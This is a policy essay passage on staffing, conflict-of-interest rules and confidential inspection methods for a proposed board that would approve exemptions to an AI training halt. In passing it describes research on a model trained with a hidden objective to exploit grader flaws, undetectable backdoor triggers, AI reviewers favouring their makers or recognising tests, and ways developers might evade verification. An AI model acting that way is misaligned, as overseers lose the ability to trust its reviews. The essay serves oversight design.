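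A ban on appointing developers' employees is simple to enforce, but it treats a junior web designer at an AI company like the person who leads its largest training runs. It can also miss business owners and paid consultants, who can have more to gain than employees and be harder to spot. In April 2025 the FDA said it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official members of its committees wherever the law allowed. But the industry representatives on its drug committees did not vote, and they openly represented industry.

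Cooling-off periods can apply before or after service on the board. A long wait between leaving a developer and joining the board lets a member's knowledge go out of date and doesn't address any shares the member still holds. A wait between leaving the board and joining a developer gives members less reason to favour a future employer, but few good engineers will accept it unless the board keeps paying them during it. A shorter wait before service and a longer, paid one afterwards would keep members' knowledge more current.

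### Who pays for the board?

Even if its members have no personal conflicts, a board can depend on a donor with a stake in its decisions. The pooled funding that Tucker and colleagues propose for the UN panel would make it less dependent on any one donor, but avoiding donors altogether is difficult. Tech Policy Press published their criticism of a panel funded partly by the Omidyar Network Fund, and disclosed that it had itself received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

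An exemption board could instead charge all large developers a levy based on how many advanced chips they own. Applying for an exemption, or getting one, would not change what a developer owed. The board would then avoid the Seabed Authority's problem of expecting money from the activity it licenses.

Those who pay a levy may demand something in return. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and every five years their representatives negotiate with the agency over its goals, including how quickly it completes reviews. The founders of an exemption board could fix the levy in the treaty and give developers no part in setting review deadlines.

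### When four of nine members have ties

Suppose the board has nine members and needs six present to decide a case, and the application for the side-effects model arrives. Four members declare ties:

- A training engineer holds options in the applicant from an earlier job.
- A capability evaluator runs a university laboratory that uses the applicant's chips for free.
- An interpretability researcher consults for a rival.
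- A security specialist owns $300,000 of shares in another rival.

All four withdraw, leaving five members, which is too few for the board to sit. The five are a specialist in biological and chemical misuse, a safety engineer, a risk analyst, a social scientist and the public member. Even if the rules let them decide, none could check the training code.

A waiver could readmit the capability evaluator, whose tie is indirect. The FDA grants waivers when it judges that a financial interest is too small to matter or that its need for the member's expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict. In January 2025 it let a member who held between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms take part in a meeting, partly because the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

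Waivers can make a small board more likely to approve dangerous runs. Assume again that members judge independently and are right 70% of the time, and that approval takes two thirds of the votes. A full board of nine would approve 2.5% of dangerous runs, and a board of six would approve 7%. If one of the six were the evaluator and always voted for the applicant, the board would approve 16%.

Replacing all four members with alternates who have no ties avoids this risk. The alternates need to come from the same fields and keep up with the board's work, which means paying them even when they aren't needed. Someone who picks the alternates after seeing the application could choose people likely to favor a particular decision, so the board should draw them by lot from a list it published beforehand.

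A larger pool of members makes a shortage less likely. If each member has a 30% chance of a tie to any given case, a board of nine that needs six members without ties will lack a quorum in about 27% of cases. With a pool of 18, the board will fail to find six in only about three cases in 10,000. The real figure would be higher, because a large developer may fund many researchers in the same field, so their ties would occur together.

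The four members could also give evidence without voting, much as the methyl bromide committee's guidelines allowed. The training engineer could explain what the code does, and the rival's consultant might point out a weakness the applicant had not mentioned. But witnesses can be biased. In the public hearings at 161 FDA meetings between 2015 and 2023, 43% of speakers reported a conflict of interest, according to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest*. The board should call its own witnesses, including some who expect the run to go badly, and test witnesses' claims instead of relying on its ability to discount biased ones.

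For this case, the best arrangement is probably four alternates drawn by lot, with the original members available to answer questions. A waiver should be a last resort for a field where everyone has ties, and should not allow the person who receives it to vote.

### Do strict rules exclude the people who know most?

In 2007 Congress limited how many conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant, which effectively kept many experts with conflicts off its committees until Congress removed the limit in 2012. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that after the limit was introduced, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased. This is the strongest evidence against strict rules. Less experienced members may have found it harder to challenge a company's presentation. An increase in approvals would be especially harmful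 on an exemption board, whose main concern is avoiding wrongful ones.

The same study found that the link between ties and votes depended on how the researchers defined a tie. Members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but less likely under a broader one. Well-known experts consult for many companies, and they may also be the most confident about rejecting a weak application.

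An FDA committee meeting in July 2026 illustrates the opposite danger. The committee had to advise whether pharmacies could make seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for healing wounds and losing weight. So many seats were vacant that it started with only three voting members, according to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm. After the FDA filled the seats, seven members had ties to peptide businesses, according to BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026). Some owned clinics that sold peptides. Days before the meeting, the FDA added several more experts, including academics without such ties, according to PBS News.

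FDA staff recommended against all seven substances, but the committee narrowly supported six. PBS News reported that members from academia mostly voted against. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) notes that nobody had rigorously tested the proposed uses of four of the peptides. The clinic owners may have known more than anyone else in the room about how patients use peptides, but that is different from knowing whether the evidence shows peptides are safe. Similarly, the engineer who knows most about a training run is not necessarily the best judge of whether the finished model could be dangerous.

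In September 2026, the FDA began a national search for more committee members, both scientists and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). Its 2025 policy on industry employees has an exception for rare cases in which only an employee of a regulated company has the necessary expertise. An exemption board that copied this exception might have to use it for almost every application, because much of the knowledge about training frontier models exists only inside the companies that would apply.

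## Are there enough reviewers outside the developers?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules help only if they leave enough qualified people to serve on the board. Governments and independent testing groups employ a few hundred people who understand frontier AI, but few of them have carried out or closely inspected a frontier training run.

### Who works outside the companies

Britain has the largest government team, the UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Many of its staff came from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

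The British institute's American counterpart was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. The British institute has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If it still has the roughly 250 people it had in August 2025, the American centre has about 80 at most. Congress has given the American centre $10 million a year for three years running, FedScoop reported. The centre has also lost staff and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. An administration can therefore exclude a specialist for political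 reasons even when the conflict-of-interest rules would allow the appointment.

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, or roughly 165, according to a newer figure from Forkast. Just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, and most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Because they have a law to enforce, the office could spare few of them to review exemption requests.

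Outside government, METR in California and Apollo Research in London test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Each had a few dozen staff in 2025. About 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, some of them for developers.

Private firms can't yet provide enough outside reviewers. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent market for checking AI developers exists, so governments will have to supply the first reviewers. But few new researchers choose government. Stanford University's AI Index reported that about 71% of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from about 41% in 2011. Most of the rest stayed in universities.

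### Understanding AI and having trained it

Suppose the developer of the drug side-effects model has reserved 3,000 chips for two months, enough for a run five times as large as the one it describes. It says it needs spares because chips often fail. A reviewer who has only read about training might accept this, but someone who has run a large cluster would know that failures might justify a tenth more chips, not five times as many. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days but still kept the training going more than 90% of the time.

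Working at a developer doesn't always give someone experience of training models. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, which is a different job from running a training cluster. Much of the institute's work is testing finished models, which doesn't teach people how to run a cluster either. But its researchers get what it calls privileged access to companies' development methods, and METR has examined internal data at Anthropic, so some staff at both organisations have seen more than finished models.

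Nobody has counted the people with real experience of frontier training. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on its V3 report, including data annotators and business staff, and Google credited more than 3,000 on its Gemini 2.5 report. A reasonable guess seems to be 2,000 people worldwide, nearly all of whom work for a likely applicant or own shares in one.

The companies also hire people who study them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, lists 18 writers and advisers. One has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI.

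### An estimate of supply and demand

The following estimate is only as good as its assumptions, most of which are guesses. On the supply side, they are:

- The three government bodies, METR and Apollo Research have 220 technical staff between them: 100 in Britain, 40 in the United States, 30 in the EU and 50 at the two testing groups.
- One in five has carried out a frontier training run or inspected one closely.
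- Conflicts of interest exclude half of these training specialists, since most of them learned the work at a developer, and 30% of the others.
- A quarter of those who remain are willing to join and free to do so.

In this estimate, the board receives 60 applications a year for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Dozens of requests a year seem likely, since the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over ten times that amount by mid-2025. Each application takes six reviewers four weeks, and two of the six must be training specialists. That is about five and a half person-months. The review of DeepMind's safety case took four, but these reviewers would also have to check code and data. Each reviewer works 40 weeks a year.

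| | Training specialists | Other technical reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Working outside the developers | 44 | 176 |
| Without a conflict of interest | 22 | 123 |
| Willing and free to join | 5 or 6 | 31 |
| Needed full-time | 12 | 24 |

Based on these figures, the board could find enough people who understand AI, and university researchers would add many more. But it would find fewer than half the training specialists it needs.

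The number of applications matters most because it is the hardest to predict. With 20 a year, the board would need only four training specialists and would have no shortage, but with 200 it would need 40. The other assumptions are probably off by less, and even doubling the share of people willing to join would leave the board one specialist short. The founders can influence the number of applications through the treaty's wording. If the treaty required applicants to show that no existing model could do the job, many developers would have no reason to apply.

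The estimate also leaves out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which both MIRI drafts would have reviewed. Thousands of university groups and small companies could afford the smallest of these runs. If the board received 2,000 such requests a year, and each took a training specialist one day to review, it would need ten more specialists.

### Would a halt free enough specialists?

The best reason to doubt this shortage is that a halt would leave many people who train frontier models with much less work. If 2% of the assumed 2,000 wanted to join the board and half of those had disqualifying conflicts of interest, the board would gain 20 training specialists, more than enough for 60 applications a year.

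In 1994 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. The centre eventually supported tens of thousands of them. A halt would give governments the same reason to employ idle AI engineers, who might otherwise join a secret project.

These specialists might not be available when the board needs them most. Many applications could arrive in the first year, when many engineers would still hold shares they could not sell. Developers could also keep their best people by moving them to permitted work, such as making existing models cheaper to run, or to writing exemption applications. An engineer who hopes to return to frontier training would also benefit if the halt failed.

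If a halt worked, former developers' knowledge would go out of date more slowly because fewer new methods would appear. After ten years, though, the board would be relying on people who had not trained a frontier model since before the halt. Only exempted runs would give anyone recent experience, so each permit should require the developer to let some of the board's trainees observe the run.

### What happened when a regulator borrowed Boeing's staff

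If the board is short of specialists, it may be tempted to let the applicant's own engineers do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf while the manufacturers keep paying them. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

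About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegation unit, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 people. The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing when certification of the 737 MAX began, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The delegated work included MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

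A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international review by aviation authorities found that the FAA's own staff knew too little about MCAS to judge it.

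Delegation wasn't the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA employees about the software, so reviewers with no ties to Boeing also received false information. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation as effective. Later that year, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA now has to approve the individual company employees who do delegated work, and it must review the assumptions behind a critical design feature before delegating work on that feature.

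An exemption board could safely borrow developers' staff for narrow tasks that it can check afterwards, such as counting a run's FLOP, but it should not let them judge whether the model could be dangerous. It also needs enough specialists of its own to supervise the borrowed staff and to notice what the applicant has left out, so borrowing staff cannot make up for having no specialists. The FAA had too few specialists to notice such omissions on MCAS.

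### Higher pay

Technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The EU AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. American federal pay reaches about $250,000 at most, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Most offers for a British post advertised in July 2026 fell between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. At the top level, a technical skills allowance nearly doubles the basic salary of £74,605.

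Britain's experience suggests that a public body can recruit good people without matching company pay. Its institute grew faster than the EU office, and at least two EU staff moved there in 2025. Besides pay, the two bodies differ in how they hire. The EU office hires only EU citizens, faces pressure to balance nationalities and takes months to fill a post. The British institute set out to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy and considers applicants of almost any nationality, although the clearance for the July post normally requires five years' residence in the UK.

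An exemption board could afford to pay much more. The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee at the American centre costs about $350,000 a year in total, based on a salary of $195,200. Paying 12 training specialists $1 million each would cost $12 million a year, and the 24 other reviewers would cost $8.4 million at IFP's rate, for a total of about $20 million. By comparison, the chips for a single month-long run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP cost about $36 million at 2025 prices.

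Governments may still refuse to pay. IFP estimates that the American centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. FedScoop reported that Representative Obernolte told the centre's officials the true figure was closer to $100 million, but that his own bill would provide $20 million. Writing a levy on developers into the treaty would avoid an argument over funding every year.

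Engineers who own millions of dollars in shares are unlikely to join a board for the salary. Some may join because they no longer need a salary, but they would first have to sell the shares.

### Secondment, training and retired developers

Borrowing staff from other organisations is faster than hiring, which matters because the board may have only 30 days for a review. IFP lists temporary staff loans from other agencies among the ways to strengthen the American centre, but considers such measures too small even for a limited version of it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that the US government typically takes months to hire people, while in a crisis it might need outside experts within days. The board should therefore vet its reserve reviewers before any application arrives.

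Reviewers seconded from a developer would still be its employees, so secondment has the same weakness as the FAA's arrangement. Banning them from returning would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would then have to resign from the developer to serve. Universities and national laboratories are better sources of seconded reviewers, though they have fewer people with the necessary experience.

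Training newcomers takes longer than recruiting existing experts, but it adds to the supply of reviewers. Fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for a few months, have trained hundreds of people. Many graduates then join developers, so a board that paid for training should ask for a few years' service in return.

Trainees also need practice. Ten trainees sharing 160 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $5 million, could each complete a run of nearly 10^22 FLOP every week without needing permission under either MIRI draft. They would learn to spot bad data and unstable training, but not how a cluster of thousands of chips behaves. Nuclear inspectors get more realistic practice. Since 1980 the International Atomic Energy Agency has sent its inspectors to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, to measure real nuclear material.

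A standing international corps could recruit reviewers from every country and keep them once they were trained, but it would need to set any limit on their length of service carefully. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years, which brings in new people but forces experienced inspectors out. If AI reviewers took three years to become proficient, a seven-year limit would give the board only four years of proficient work from each.

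Retired developers would need the least training. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors photographed large metal discs that Iraq was trying to hide. John Googin, a chemist who had worked on uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge since the Second World War, recognised them as parts of calutrons, a type of enrichment machine. The United States had long since abandoned calutrons, so younger specialists had little reason to know what one looked like. A retired AI engineer might likewise recognise an old method that a developer was using to get around the rules.

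### Can AI systems review the applications?

AI assistants could reduce the shortage sooner than any programme to train new reviewers. They can read the training code, recalculate the FLOP, search the data for hazardous material and compare the plan with thousands of published papers. If they halved the time people spent on each review, the board would need six specialists in AI training instead of 12, about as many as it could expect to find.

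There is evidence that such assistants help. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, which was far less capable than today's models, to criticise computer code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model did alone.

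The companies most likely to apply for exemptions also build the best AI assistants. If Anthropic asked for an exemption, the board would have to decide whether Claude, Anthropic's model, could judge the request fairly. A developer could train its model to favour the company, deliberately or by accident. In a 2024 experiment by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, language models could often recognise summaries they had written, and rated them above others that people considered equally good. Developers will probably use their own models to write their applications, so the same bias could affect those models' reviews. The experiment didn't test whether a model favours its maker's plans, so the board would need to test that itself.

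The board could test whether an AI assistant favours its maker by planting known flaws in practice applications. Suppose the assistant finds 18 of 20 flaws when another company's name is on the file, but only 11 when its maker's name is. The board should then not use it to review its maker's requests. A good result would be less conclusive than a bad one, since the model might recognise that it is being tested.

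The board could also use AI assistants from several companies and a freely available model that it runs on its own computers, but it should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

The board needs to trust an AI assistant less when using it to find problems than when using it to rule them out. If a competitor's model finds 40,000 nerve-agent records in the side-effects developer's training data, a chemist can check the file, and a false alarm wastes only an afternoon. But if the applicant's own model finds nothing hazardous in the data, nobody can confirm this without repeating the search. The board can therefore use almost any model to look for reasons to refuse a run, but it should never approve a run just because an assistant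 found no problem.

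## How can reviewers examine secret training plans?

Reviewers, and any AI assistants they use, can only check what the developer shows them. To judge the drug side-effects model before it is trained, they would have to read most of the details the developer is keenest to keep from competitors.

| What reviewers need | Why they need it | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | To check that the run matches the plan | Methods that get more ability out of the same computation |
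| Training data | To find hazardous material, or text the application doesn't mention | Unpublished drug trials, and the hazardous material itself |
| Compute budget | To check the FLOP count and look for spare capacity | How many chips the developer has and when its next model is due |
| Architecture, the model's internal design | To compare it with models whose abilities are known | Design choices that took years of experiments |
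| Results of smaller runs | To forecast the large one | Which ideas worked and which failed |
| Internal risk assessments | To learn what the developer's own staff worry about | How to misuse the model or get around its safeguards |

Anyone who reads a rival's plan may learn how to build a stronger system. Suppose the code contains a new method that halves the computation needed for a given level of ability. A competitor who learned it could stay within the limit of 10^24 FLOP and still train a model that would otherwise have needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A leak would therefore weaken the halt as well as hurt the applicant.

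The model and its training data are much easier to protect than the new training method. A model with 100 billion parameters fills about 200 gigabytes, and 5 trillion tokens of text fill roughly 20 terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much, so controls on storage devices and networks protect both fairly well. But the method might fit on one page, and a reviewer who has read it will still know it after leaving the board.

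### Why a model's answers are not enough

Developers reveal the least under black-box access, where reviewers can only ask a model questions and read its answers. Before a training run, reviewers could question only the developer's earlier models.

Reviewers who can only question a model may miss a serious problem, even when the model is finished. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training. They then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, but the result is consistent with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), in which Stephen Casper and colleagues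 argued that testers can't try every possible question but can use the parameters to search directly for inputs that cause problems. They also wanted auditors to see code, documentation, data and internal test results.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can give a model a secret trigger that no efficient tester could find from the model's answers. For some simple kinds of model, even a tester with the parameters and training data could not find it. This is a reason to inspect the training process itself.

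### What the drafts and the FRONTIER Act promise

Both MIRI drafts and the FRONTIER Act provide for much more than black-box access. The July 2026 US House text of the bill has separate rules for the annual auditor and the licensed verifier.

| | What reviewers may see | Limits on reviewers | Who else gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book treaty | All training code, with supervised access to all data | Logged access and protection against copying | No state, unless the run breaks the treaty |
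| November draft | All code and data | Supervised, logged access and no removal of storage devices | The United States and China |
| FRONTIER Act: auditor | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | Possible limits on notes and copies, and review on the developer's premises | The public gets a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act: verifier | Everything reasonably necessary, without redactions | "Reasonable" protocols, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets | The government and the developer get the report together |

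The two MIRI drafts differ most on information sharing. Under the November draft, an American developer that wanted an exemption would have to let the Chinese government learn its methods, and a Chinese developer would have to let the US government learn its methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but accept that risk so that each side can check the other for itself.

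The book treaty avoids this by keeping declared training runs secret from member states. But if the rule also covers carveouts, the governments on the council would have to rely on the Director-General's opinion when voting, because the agency couldn't show them the details of the runs. A better rule would let governments see the findings, the test results and any dissent, but not the training methods.

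Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier must describe any "material" limit on what it could see, which lets readers judge how far to trust a favourable report. But the verifier decides which limits are material, and one that wants to keep its customer may decide that few are. An exemption board should list every refusal of access, including those it considers minor.

The bill also lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the government an unredacted copy. Under another clause, however, the government gets a redacted copy of the annual audit. Congress would have to choose between the two approaches. An exemption board should clearly get unredacted copies, because it can't approve a run based on redacted documents.

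### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they also saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it expected.

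In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR reported that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

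Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An exemption board would want much the same information to forecast what a training run will produce.

Outsiders can check some of METR's reasoning. It published an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, based on benchmark scores, and showed that other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. But METR settled on a figure of about two partly because of evidence that readers cannot see, so they have to trust its judgement.

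Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on redactions. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. The public statement was compatible with all this but sounded considerably more reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

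Someone should therefore compare the confidential and public versions of any report and say whether the cuts change its meaning. METR was able to do this when Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was more limited. It covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey, but METR did not review whether the company was right to keep these private.

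METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill throughout the 2026 study. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. The institute did test Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. An exemption board would be in a much stronger position, because it could refuse permission. Under the book treaty, giving inspectors too little access to data is enough reason to deny a run.

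Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff got company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This helps METR see more, but Anthropic still regards information about computation and training as too commercially sensitive to publish.

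### Who may read the full report?

The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic about them. On 4 December, the company refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can keep it secret.

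Byrne's argument is sound but incomplete. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and other parliaments could ask for the same access. An exemption treaty should specify who may read the confidential version. If it lets each developer decide, governments will not find out what they are not allowed to see until they have to vote.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Research on the loss of control over AI is young and has no settled methods for measuring the risk. If a board reads training plans in confidence and keeps the evidence secret, other researchers also cannot find its mistakes or learn from its cases.

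A board could answer much of this objection by publishing its tests and their results while keeping training methods secret. A competitor would learn little about how to train a better model from reading how reviewers tested the side-effects model for knowledge of poisons. The board would have to withhold some test questions, since a good test of toxin design could help a poisoner.

### How chemical inspectors keep secrets

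Chemical companies had similar worries when governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, because inspectors might learn how they made their products. The convention's Confidentiality Annex deals with this in some detail. For an ordinary inspection by the OPCW, it works roughly like this:

1. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. At least 30 days before an employee gets clearance to see confidential information about a country, the organisation notifies that country.
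2. When inspectors arrive, the country may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection.
3. Inspectors request only what they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to notice.
4. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting that site can stay there under lock and key.
5. At headquarters, staff classify the information by sensitivity and store it, where possible, in a form that does not identify the plant. Only people who need it for their work may see it.
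6. The organisation publishes nothing about the site without the country's express consent, apart from general information that the member states have decided to release.

The convention also allows managed access during challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Under managed access, the country and the inspectors negotiate how the team will see a sensitive place. The country may remove papers, cover equipment or log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. It can also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of visiting all of them.

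A country that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is harmless, perhaps by lifting part of a cover. The inspectors then report how much access they had and whether it was enough. The country may ask the secretariat to keep unrelated confidential information out of the version of the report that governments receive. The secretariat makes the final decision, whereas in METR's study Anthropic made it.

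If confidential information leaks from the OPCW, the Director-General must investigate and discipline any staff member found responsible. If the breach is serious, the Director-General can waive that person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case. A special commission deals with breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. But the convention protects the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company could not recover its losses from the organisation. An exemption board could set up a compensation fund, though a leaked training method might be worth more than any fund could pay.

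The OPCW has carried out thousands of inspections at chemical plants under these confidentiality rules. There is less evidence for managed access, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. States have practised such inspections, but nobody knows how well managed access would work against a country that had something to hide.

Reviewers of AI training runs could easily copy the test for listed chemicals by checking whether the side-effects model's training data contain records of known nerve agents, without reading the rest of the data. Training code is harder to check because nobody can list in advance every method that would make a model dangerous. If the developer hides the one new part of its code, that is probably the part reviewers most need to see.

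### Secure rooms and fingerprints

Reviewers can read code in a secure room without any new technology. In American patent cases, the opposing side's experts commonly read source code on a computer without a network connection and may print only a limited number of pages. The FRONTIER Act's limits on notes and copying would allow a similar arrangement.

A board's reviewers should work on a computer that the board owns, because a company that controls the computer can erase their work, even by accident. When The New York Times and the Daily News sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, their experts searched its training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. The company recovered most of the data, but without the original file names and folder structure, so the newspapers had to redo much of the work.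 Their lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

The developer could also show reviewers one program and run another. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. From 2010, staff at a Huawei-funded centre in Oxfordshire, later overseen by British officials, examined the company's source code. In 2019, the centre's oversight board could still give only limited assurance, partly because it was hard to confirm that the code the staff had examined was the code running in British networks.

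A cryptographic hash would help inspectors check that the code on the training cluster is the code the board approved. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character gives a completely different fingerprint. The board would record the fingerprint of the approved code, and inspectors would compute it again from the code loaded onto the cluster. Hashes are ready to use, cost almost nothing and reveal practically nothing about the code, but inspectors still have to make sure that the chips are running that file and no other.

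### Questions sent to the data

Reviewers can also query the data without taking it off the developer's computers. A reviewer writes a short program, tests it on invented records, and submits it to the developer. The developer's computer runs the program on the real data and returns only the answer, such as the number of records that mention nerve agents. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software for this, and outside researchers have used it to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

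The method works well for counts and averages, but a long series of narrow questions can reveal the records, so somebody has to limit the questions. The developer could also remove the suspicious records before reviewers ask anything. Recording a fingerprint of the data would at least show whether the developer later trained on different data.

Sometimes the board and the applicant both have information to keep secret. The board's list of the most dangerous molecules could help a poisoner, so the board can't give it to every applicant. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip designed to keep the computer's owner from reading its contents, could compare the list with the applicant's data and reveal only the number of matches. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested such an arrangement in 2024, using the small public model GPT-2 as a stand-in for a secret one.

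Enclaves, the protected areas of a processor, are not yet safe against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, American researchers reported that they could tap a server's memory with less than $1,000 of equipment and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. A developer has physical access to everything in its own data centre, so the board would have to guard the machine or bring its own.

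### Can a developer prove what it computed?

A zero-knowledge proof would be even better in principle. This cryptographic method proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model with the approved code on the approved data, without showing the board either.

Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024 and tested it on an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took about a tenth of a second, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step of roughly 15 billion operations. At that speed, the same machine would need more than five billion years to prove a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Better methods and more computers will reduce this time, but founders should not design a board that depends on these proofs.

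Repeating parts of the training takes much less computing than repeating all of it. Dami Choi and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023. The developer records the order of its data and saves frequent checkpoints. Inspectors then repeat a few stretches of training and check whether they reach the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact because chips round numbers slightly differently, so inspectors must allow some tolerance.

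If the developer cheated in a fraction f of the stretches and inspectors repeat k of them at random, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − f)^k.

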